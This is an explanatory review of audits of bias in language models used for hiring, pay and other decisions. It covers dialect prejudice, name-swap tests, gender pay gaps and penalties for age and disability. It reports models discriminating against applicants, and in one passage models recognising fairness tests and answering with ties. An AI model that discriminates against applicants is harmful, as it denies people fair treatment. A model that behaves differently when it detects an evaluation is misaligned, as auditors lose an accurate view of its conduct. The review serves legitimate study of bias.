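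To measure judgements of character, the researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The words that the older models associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white Americans had also chosen to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the researchers asked about African Americans openly, but all negative when they gave the models only the dialect.

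Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match the writers to occupations. The jobs the models associated least with the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree, while those they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, but this association explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige between jobs.

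Finally, they set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others.

A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of guilt, so e in the formula was close to zero. The trials therefore show clearly that dialect can sway a verdict when the evidence doesn't settle it, but they are a poor guide to how often dialect would change a decision based on a full file. Dialect is more likely to enter hiring through interview transcripts and social-media posts than through résumés, which few people write in dialect.

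The prejudice persists in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three rated the standard versions higher on almost every positive trait and lower on the negative ones. When the models saw both versions together, the differences generally grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference divided by its standard deviation rose by a mean of 52%. In some other versions of Llama, comparison did not consistently enlarge the bias. Where comparison does enlarge it, tests that rate applicants one at a time will understate the bias that occurs when a recruiter asks a model to rank a shortlist.

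Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, showed ten models passages in standard German and in one of seven regional dialects. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then chose, for example, which of them should visit a careers-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. A score of 1 means that the dialect writer always got the job needing less education, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, which means that it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education about 19 times in 20. In these decision tasks, 22 comparisons between models of the same family showed a significant difference, and the larger model was more biased in all of them.

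Like any forced choice, the task exaggerates the practical effect of a weak preference. The result is harder to explain as a reaction to untidy text. Bui and colleagues put random errors into standard German, and on most traits the models judged the writers of that text less negatively than dialect writers. Hofmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using English with errors added and Appalachian English.

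The results of newer experiments conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues on what happens when a prompt names the group. Bui and colleagues found that describing someone as a dialect writer usually increased the bias, and Kondapally and colleagues often found the same when models compared two tweets. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race while the others named a dialect. Developers have put much more effort into preventing racist answers than into preventing contempt for dialects.

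*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test, with 15 pairs of sentences. Asked to choose between "software engineer" and "janitor", Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect writers and 8 of the 15 standard ones. Two other models showed little or no difference. Claude's gap disappeared when it was told to check step by step whether the wording had influenced its answer. That fits the ambiguity argument, since the instruction rules out wording as a basis for the choice, but 15 pairs are too few to rely on.

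Smaller differences in style also affect scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions. Both answers had the same content, but only one included phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models scored the answers on a five-point rubric. The hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% lower than the confident ones, which averaged 3.28.

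The experiment by Kharchenko and colleagues is better evidence that an answer's manner can determine its score when the content is equal, even with a rubric, than that women face a hidden penalty. They present the result as such a penalty because women hedge more in interviews. But the study they cite counted 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, which is too small a difference to lower women's scores much on average. An employer might also reasonably prefer a confident answer for some jobs.

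### Passing the direct question

Some questions, such as whether women are worse managers than men, have a well-known acceptable answer that post-training teaches models to give. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for bias with questions that have no such answer. Jessica (2024) gives an example in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of the work. The prompt lists words such as "home", "parents", "wedding" and "management", and asks the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The models tended to pair the woman's name with the home words and the man's name with the office words.

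Bui and colleagues, who adapted the test for dialects, score it in a way that also works for Julia and Ben:

score = (share of Julia's words that are home words) + (share of Ben's words that are work words) − 1

If a model gives Julia six home words and one work word, and gives Ben the opposite, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.71. A model whose choices didn't depend on the names would score zero on average.

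Bai and colleagues also had the models make relative decisions about people, such as which of two people should get which role. They never asked the models to state a prejudice. The associations from the word task predicted the decisions. The researchers call these biases implicit, a term psychologists use for associations people may be unaware of. In a model, it means only that bias appears in indirect tests and not in direct ones.

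A forced choice between two names is still very different from a recruiter reading one résumé. A study with complete applications is more useful for understanding how recruiters read résumés.

### Salaries, job lists and recommendations

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection. They completed each one in twelve versions, as a man and as a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve. The versions for men and women differed in three ways:

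- the name and courtesy title, such as Mr or Mrs
- the pronouns after the name
- some descriptive wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead" where a woman was "empathetic" and a "people manager"

A line about affiliations, and for some groups a language, also signalled ethnicity, but it was the same for both sexes.

Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior HR expert with training in fairness. They estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. All three tasks were open-ended, especially the salary estimate, because the prompt named no vacancy, employer or budget.

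The male versions received the higher mean salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's mean, or from $756 to $2,715 a year, and it stayed positive under 48 different analyses. It was not reliably smaller for the senior role. Only GPT-3.5, of the five models, showed a significant reduction for that role when judging the whole profile. When Keita and colleagues told the models to go by the name only, while still supplying the full résumé, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations.

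Those figures combine the effect of being identified as a man with the effect of being described in masculine terms. To separate them, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also made crossed versions, with a man's name, title and pronouns above the feminine wording and a woman's above the masculine wording. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so four models took part. The effects in the recruiter role, as a percentage of the mean estimate for the original female versions, were:

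| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Masculine wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4 (not significant) | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama | +1.3 | +2.3 | +3.7 |
| Mistral | +1.2 | +2.5 | +3.7 |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect only for Llama, at 2.0%. Overall, they had a detectable effect in four of the eight cases, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap and the wording accounted for the rest. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases.

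If changing only the name, title and pronouns changes the result, that is disparate treatment. The effect of wording is harder to interpret, because a phrase such as "business leader" could count as information about a person's experience. The wording effect would disadvantage women only to the extent that real women describe themselves in the feminine terms. Keita and colleagues used phrases that a language model had generated and did not check them with human raters.

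The other outputs showed much less. The job lists for matched men and women shared few titles, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, repeating an identical prompt changed the list about as much as changing the sex did. The top suggestion was more often a managerial job for men, but only by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the men's descriptions already contained more managerial phrases. The recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés. Differences between ethnic groups varied from model to model. In a separate check, models identified the ethnic group in only 8% of the White versions, mostly answering that they could not tell, so the comparisons between ethnic groups are less reliable than those between men and women.

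The salary gap is consistent but modest, and the models are not current. GPT-3.5 has been withdrawn, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small.

### Is the open question to blame?

These experiments show that identity and style can affect answers to open questions. They do not establish that the openness is the cause, because none of them also included a factual question about the same applicants. A direct test would use the same résumé, name and model throughout, but ask in some requests whether the applicant has two years of payroll work and in others whether the applicant is a good fit. The factual question would need to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes, since a model that always answers correctly cannot show a gap.

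Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, come close to this design, though all three of their questions are open. They gave seven models 120 résumés under different names and asked, in separate requests, for a qualification rating from 1 to 10, a hiring decision and a pay offer. The models generally rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé, and were 14% more likely to hire them. Five of the seven models still offered women less pay, but the difference across all industries was under three cents in the dollar.

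A single fixed attitude towards women is unlikely to produce both results. More plausibly, each question brings in a different association, one for merit and another for money. Alternatively, developers may have taught the models in post-training not to turn women down, but given little thought to salaries. Either way, the résumé did not determine the answer. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that asking the models for a reason made them between 15% and 40% less likely to hire, a large change given that the instruction adds no information about the applicant. The models they tested, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are all old.

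Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about applications with little information. They found extra penalties on résumés without work experience, as the argument predicts, but this finding concerns missing evidence about the applicant, not the form of the question.

The main counter-argument is that prejudice has less influence on better models' verdicts because these models make more use of the evidence. In Wang and colleagues' study, for instance, post-training greatly increased the weight of qualifications in the models' choices. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 work by Iso and colleagues that found recent models less biased on explicit attributes such as race and gender. Name-swap tests of callbacks also no longer show the old preference for white-sounding names. However, dialect prejudice was strong in GPT-5 Mini, and it increased with model size. The newest models in these experiments,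 GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are both small models from 2025, so it is still unclear whether the counter-argument holds for the strongest models.

How much closer attention to qualifications helps depends on whether the lean grows too. For an applicant with moderately good evidence (e = 1), the original lean of −0.5 produces an 11-point gap between the groups. If a better model gives the evidence four times the weight and the lean stays the same, the gap falls to about one point. If the lean also grows fourfold, the gap is still 10 points, and for applicants whose evidence is evenly balanced it rises from 12 points to 38. Wang and colleagues' results for sex and race are closer to this second case, because those advantages grew slightly more than the weight of qualifications did. The disability penalty grew less, so the change could help disabled applicants with strong files but hurt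 those with borderline ones.

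## Whom do language models favour when only the name changes?

Researchers measure the direction and size of a model's preference by giving it the same application under different names, a test usually called an audit. Some older systems in these audits favoured white and male names. Most chat models released since 2024 slightly favour women, and they either slightly favour Black names or show no measurable racial preference. There are exceptions, and some audits of the same model contradict each other.

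### Embedding rankers

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models based on Mistral 7B. They used 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They headed each résumé with a first name associated with Black or white men or women, followed by the surname Williams, whose bearers are about as likely to be Black as white. The models ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to each job description, and Wilson and Caliskan checked whether each group had an equal share of the top places.

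Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the other 6.3%. Women's names did better than men's in 11.1% of the tests. Black men's names fared worst, and the University of Washington (2024) reported that the models never favoured them over white men's names.

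These percentages count tests, so they don't show how much a white name helped. If the tests were large enough, a ranker that picked 52 white-named résumés for every 48 Black-named ones would count as favouring white names in every test. Small effects can still matter in a ranking, because the scores are close together. On average, résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on similarity to the job description than those from the wrong occupation.

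The racial result also depends on how common the names are. In the main comparison, the white names were more frequent in text than the Black ones, in line with the larger white population. John, for instance, is more common than any of the Black men's names. Wilson and Caliskan also tried white names exactly as frequent as the Black ones, such as Daniel to match Jackson and Spencer to match Abdul. The choice between the two methods could change which race the models favoured in most tests. The rankers may have been responding partly to rarity, which would still disadvantage applicants with rare names but suggests a different cause from hostile associations. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could also raise the number of biased results by 22.2%.

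### Chat models from 2023 and 2024

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from real-world data and added a random name. Differences in qualifications average out in a sample this large, even though the résumés did not come in matched pairs.

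Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences. On the same scale, Black applicants averaged (0.379 − 0.303)/2, or 0.038, and white applicants averaged (0.223 + 0)/2, or 0.112. The racial gap was only about 0.07 points because the advantage for Black women offset the penalty for Black men.

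An and colleagues translated scores into decisions by supposing that an employer accepts every résumé scoring at least 80, as about 35% did. Black women would then be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Those figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.91 between Black men and Black women, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

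The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, reports that all five models favoured women. The summary is inconsistent about Black men, who score lower in "most" models in one passage and in all five in another.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about race in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, which used real applications for teaching jobs from a large public school district in Texas. They included the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and recorded interview answers, according to an earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes,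 and changed the names, titles and pronouns to match. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, picked at random, so that it could not reveal the applicant's race.

The models wrote a paragraph about each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then rated professionalism, experience and fit, and finally gave an overall hiring rating from 1 to 5. All eleven models, from Claude Instant and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly favoured women and non-white applicants. In their *Supplemental Material*, Gaebler and colleagues report resulting differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points, largest at the strictest cut-offs.

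The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the prompt, and again without the interview transcripts, and found the same pattern. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. This was a useful check because a model might have inferred that a diverse district wanted diverse teachers, but the results barely changed.

### Fourteen models and the same pairs

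The studies above used different applicants, so a disagreement between them might come from the applicants instead of the models. Gao and colleagues avoided this by giving the same applications to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each model considered every applicant separately and answered yes or no to offering a phone screen. Gao and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer, to minimise random variation.

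If a model gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. The result depends on the discordant pairs, in which only one applicant gets a yes:

gap = (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and N is the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the calculation is:

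(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212

White names therefore had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares b and c:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference on average, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186.

The table gives the results for all 14 models. A positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. The callback rates come from the race test.

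| Model | Released | Callback rate | White − Black (points) | Male − female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
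| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

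(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. After a correction for the number of models tested, the gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant, leaving seven models that favoured Black names. Ten of the 12 later models with a result for sex favoured women, or nine after the correction. None significantly favoured white or male names.

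Most of the gaps are small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.8 points with an overall callback rate of only 25%. That implies rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is relatively larger when measured by rejections. It rejected only about 9% of applicants, but rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

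GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap in either test. On race, the gap was (871 − 904)/24,024, or −0.14 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic was about 0.6. But the model gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of those differences may be noise, because models that run on a provider's servers can vary in their answers even on settings meant to prevent it. The rest would mean that particular names helped or hurt applicants without a consistent pattern by race, so an applicant could still lose an interview because of their name even though the model passes a test of racial bias.

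### Choosing between a man and a woman

A recruiter may ask a model to choose between candidates instead of judging each one separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models 700 job descriptions covering 70 professions, each with two CVs from the matching profession, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid decisions, and all 22 favoured women.

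Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time. A model that judged only the content would pick the same CV both times, once under each name. Suppose f is the share of pairs in which the model chose the woman both times, and m is the share in which it chose the man both times. The women's share of all choices is then:

(1 + f − m) / 2

For this to equal 56.9%, f − m must be about 0.14. So in at least 14 of every 100 pairs, the models chose whichever CV had the woman's name, both before and after the names were swapped.

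When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's scores were higher by a negligible amount. The two results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal a preference too weak to change a score. An employer who used the separate ratings might therefore see no problem, even though men were chosen 0.76 times as often as women in the paired test, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

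### More recent models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five larger and newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 basic profiles for each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and gave every profile 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four.

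None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rate was 56% and the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found were in the same direction.

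To check whether their test could detect a difference, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage data. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. With larger samples in hiring, they could exclude a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names. These results make a large name effect in the five models unlikely, at least with short prompts and the models' reasoning mostly switched off, but they do not exclude a small one.

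### Decisions outside hiring

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested how models make many kinds of decisions about people. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), they varied people's demographics across 70 decision scenarios, so that developers could find discrimination before deploying a model. Vohra and Ravikiran list the study among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities, and Gaebler and colleagues describe its results as similar to their own. At least one audit from 2023 had therefore already found this preference, although Gao and colleagues found that a model from the same year favoured white men.

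In January 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, published *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), in which 20 models chose between two people in 24 scenarios. In half of the scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, university admission or a mortgage, and in the other half they lost something, for instance through a layoff or an eviction. For each person, the models read a document, such as an application letter or a manager's report, headed by a name and a stated sex. The models saw every pair twice, with the names and sexes swapped the second time.

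Women received 56.4% of the benefits, or 54.1% when only the name indicated sex. The preference for women was significant in ten of the twelve favourable scenarios. The two exceptions were who should get a donated organ and who should be treated first. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. The only significant difference in those scenarios was that men were more likely to be blamed for a couple's conflict.

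If the models simply favoured women, they should have chosen men for layoffs and evictions about as often as they chose women for promotions. They didn't, possibly because the documents gave clearer grounds for a choice in the unfavourable scenarios. Two incident reports about tenants may differ more clearly than two competent newspaper columns, which would leave less room for a preference to matter. Consistent with this explanation, the models chose whoever came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time in favourable scenarios, and this preference also mostly disappeared in unfavourable ones. Rozado did not test the explanation, and language models wrote all the documents, so real files might give different results.

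Race made very little difference. In favourable scenarios, white candidates did slightly worse when the prompt stated each person's ethnicity. The strength of the association was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it disappeared when only the names indicated ethnicity.

### Why the audits disagree

Studies disagree partly because they tested models released at different times, but studies of GPT-3.5 also disagree with one another. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and marked down Black men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured both women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more résumé audits of a single version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

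"GPT-3.5" covers several versions, which may account for part of this. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, whereas Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. Providers can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test a year later. Only one of the models was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. An audit can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same. The study does not show that racial preferences change as quickly, because the main bias it found favoured elite universities.

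The tasks also differed. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a short profile and had it answer with one word. Gaebler and colleagues gave it a full application and had it write an assessment before giving a rating. The longer task may have made the model rely on different associations, but nobody has run both tasks on the same version of the model with the same applicants.

Embedding models and chat models can differ even when they come from closely related base models. Wilson and Caliskan's three embedding models, all derived from Mistral 7B, mostly favoured white names. Gaebler and colleagues did not find that pattern in a chat version of Mistral 7B, and Mistral's models had smaller racial disparities than most of the others they tested. This may be because the developer trained the chat model to avoid discrimination. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of one kind of model to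 judge the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether comparing candidates changes a model's bias. Rozado found a strong preference for women when models chose between two candidates, but almost none when they rated candidates one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran report that Lukk (2026), in a test about charitable aid, found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it, but they allowed the models to declare ties, so their result does not rule out a reversal when a model must choose.

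Candidates' order in the prompt can matter as much as their identity. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, although this difference was not statistically reliable. If an audit lists one group first more often, the effect of order can look like discrimination. Uneven applications cause a similar problem. In one part of the same study, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had received different applications. After Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this, the difference was 0.01.

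The effect of a prompt's wording varies between studies. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2024 audit of hiring emails by Haozhe An and colleagues found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. Rewording the prompt made little difference to Gaebler and colleagues' results, and Vohra and Ravikiran detected no difference in theirs. Larger changes to the prompt matter more. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details about the employer, they found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

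Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical profiles under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also declared ties when otherwise identical profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not necessarily mean that they were hiding preferences. When the four profiles varied in quality, the models said unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, so this version gives better evidence about their ordinary behaviour.

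Finally, which group a model favours can depend on the output measured. Several models that give women better hiring ratings assign them lower pay, and Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in all five models they tested. Within a single set of ratings, which group appears to benefit can also depend on the employer's cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the original Texas applications, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white ones to get the top rating of 5. White applicants were more likely to get at least a 4, and the groups were almost equally likely to get at least a 3. These were real people with different qualifications, so the figures do not isolate the effect of race.

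Averages can also hide differences between criteria. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that racial gaps were larger on subjective criteria such as cultural fit and personal traits. It also reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored Black résumés 0.35 points lower and Asian résumés 0.36 points lower. This conflicts with the table above, where Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in the model's yes-or-no decisions.

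### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias during post-training produced the preference for women and minorities. Gao and colleagues propose that early models reproduced a preference for white names from their training text, that later post-training overcorrected it, and that better methods are now bringing models towards neutrality. Neither audit compared a model before and after post-training.

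The best evidence for the first idea comes from experiments by Wang, Bone and their colleagues, who compared matched pairs of base and post-trained models and found that post-training shifted choices towards women and Black candidates. Post-training is therefore a likely cause of the preferences in recent models. The experiments are weaker evidence of a reversal, because the base models in Wang and colleagues' experiment already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants.

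OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-3.5-turbo, so post-training alone can't explain why it favoured white names and later models did not. A change in post-training methods or examples could plausibly explain the difference, but developers also changed the training text, and models became more capable. Rozado points out that developers now train models partly on text from earlier models, which could pass on a preference without anyone intending it.

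In Gao and colleagues' results, the correlation between the racial gap and the gender gap is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both measures, but about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. The pattern they see as a sign of a common cause, that models favouring white names also favour men, therefore depends on that one model. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but had no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. If post-training is responsible for the gaps, it seems to have affected each separately.

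The evidence for a return to neutrality comes mostly from the OpenAI models, whose racial gap went from +2.12 points to −0.61 and then to −0.14. But GLM-5.1 came out a month after GPT-5.4-mini and still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. Model size may also matter, since the two Llama models came out four months apart and the smaller one had a far larger racial gap. A developer could separate these explanations by running the same pairs of applications on saved copies of one model from each stage of its training.

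## What do audits find on age, disability, education and nationality?

A name signals an applicant's sex and often their race. It reveals little about their age and nothing reliable about a disability, a degree or an accent, so an audit that changes only names can miss bias on all of these. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues, which covered nearly all correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. It found that human employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as they discriminated by ethnicity.

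Some of these characteristics are also harder to vary than a name. Making an applicant 20 years older means either adding 20 years of work or leaving a 20-year gap, and either change could affect the score for reasons other than age.

### Age

Graduation dates and the length of a work history usually reveal an applicant's age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no clear age difference between men and women at work. They then tested whether ChatGPT applies the same stereotype in hiring.

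In a June 2024 audit, GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, under men's and women's names matched for popularity and perceived age. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. It then scored these résumés, and about 5,000 others it had written, from 1 to 100. Each year of age added about 0.04 points, so 30 years would add about 1.2. Age raised men's scores more than women's, and older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

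The scores are weak evidence of age bias, because the model had invented the careers as well as the ages. Older applicants usually have more experience, and the scores may reflect that. The evidence that the model writes less senior careers for women is stronger, though an applicant who supplies her own dates and jobs would avoid much of the problem. Both results come from one small model.

Other evidence on age is mixed. Bone and colleagues found that post-training shifted models' choices away from candidates over 40. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then asked the reverse. All ten rejected the claim that favoured younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. The two findings are compatible because a model's stated opinion of older workers poorly predicts how it chooses between two résumés.

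### Disability

Few applicants write on a CV that they are disabled, but an award or a membership can reveal it. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) used the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled computer-science student in the United States. They made a second version by adding four items that each named a disability: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a place on a discussion panel and membership of a student organisation. They then had GPT-4 rank the two versions for a research job at a software company.

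The longer CV contained everything in the shorter one and more, so it should have come first. GPT-4 put it first in only 15 of 60 trials. Glazko and colleagues repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people and apply principles of disability justice. That version put the longer CV first 37 times.

| Disability named in the longer CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by customised GPT-4 (of 10) |
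|---|---|---|
| "Disability" only | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so the longer list of awards alone does not explain its rankings. When the researchers asked for pros and cons, it often described the disabled candidate's research as narrower, although the research was the same. It gave these reasons after ranking the CVs, so they may be justifications rather than causes. The experiment used one CV, one vacancy and one model that is now old, and ten trials per condition are too few to establish that GPT-4 penalises autism more than depression.

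Later studies found a penalty in more models. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, imitated the form on which many companies ask applicants whether they have a disability. Five small models chose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and stated qualifications, who had answered yes, no or "I do not want to answer". All five most often chose the candidate who answered no. Candidates who declined to answer were also at a disadvantage, and GPT-4o-mini chose them even less often than those who disclosed a disability.

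The forced choice probably exaggerates the practical effect, and an employer can avoid the problem by keeping the form away from the model.

Wang and colleagues estimate the size of the penalty better, because their applicants also differed in qualifications. Across 20 post-trained models, disabled applicants were 6% less likely to be chosen than equally qualified applicants without a disability, roughly the effect of six months less education. Some models favoured disabled applicants, however. The penalty was larger in occupations where more disabled people work. In earlier correspondence experiments, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The models therefore appear much less biased than people, although choosing between two profiles is a different task from deciding whether to reply to an application.

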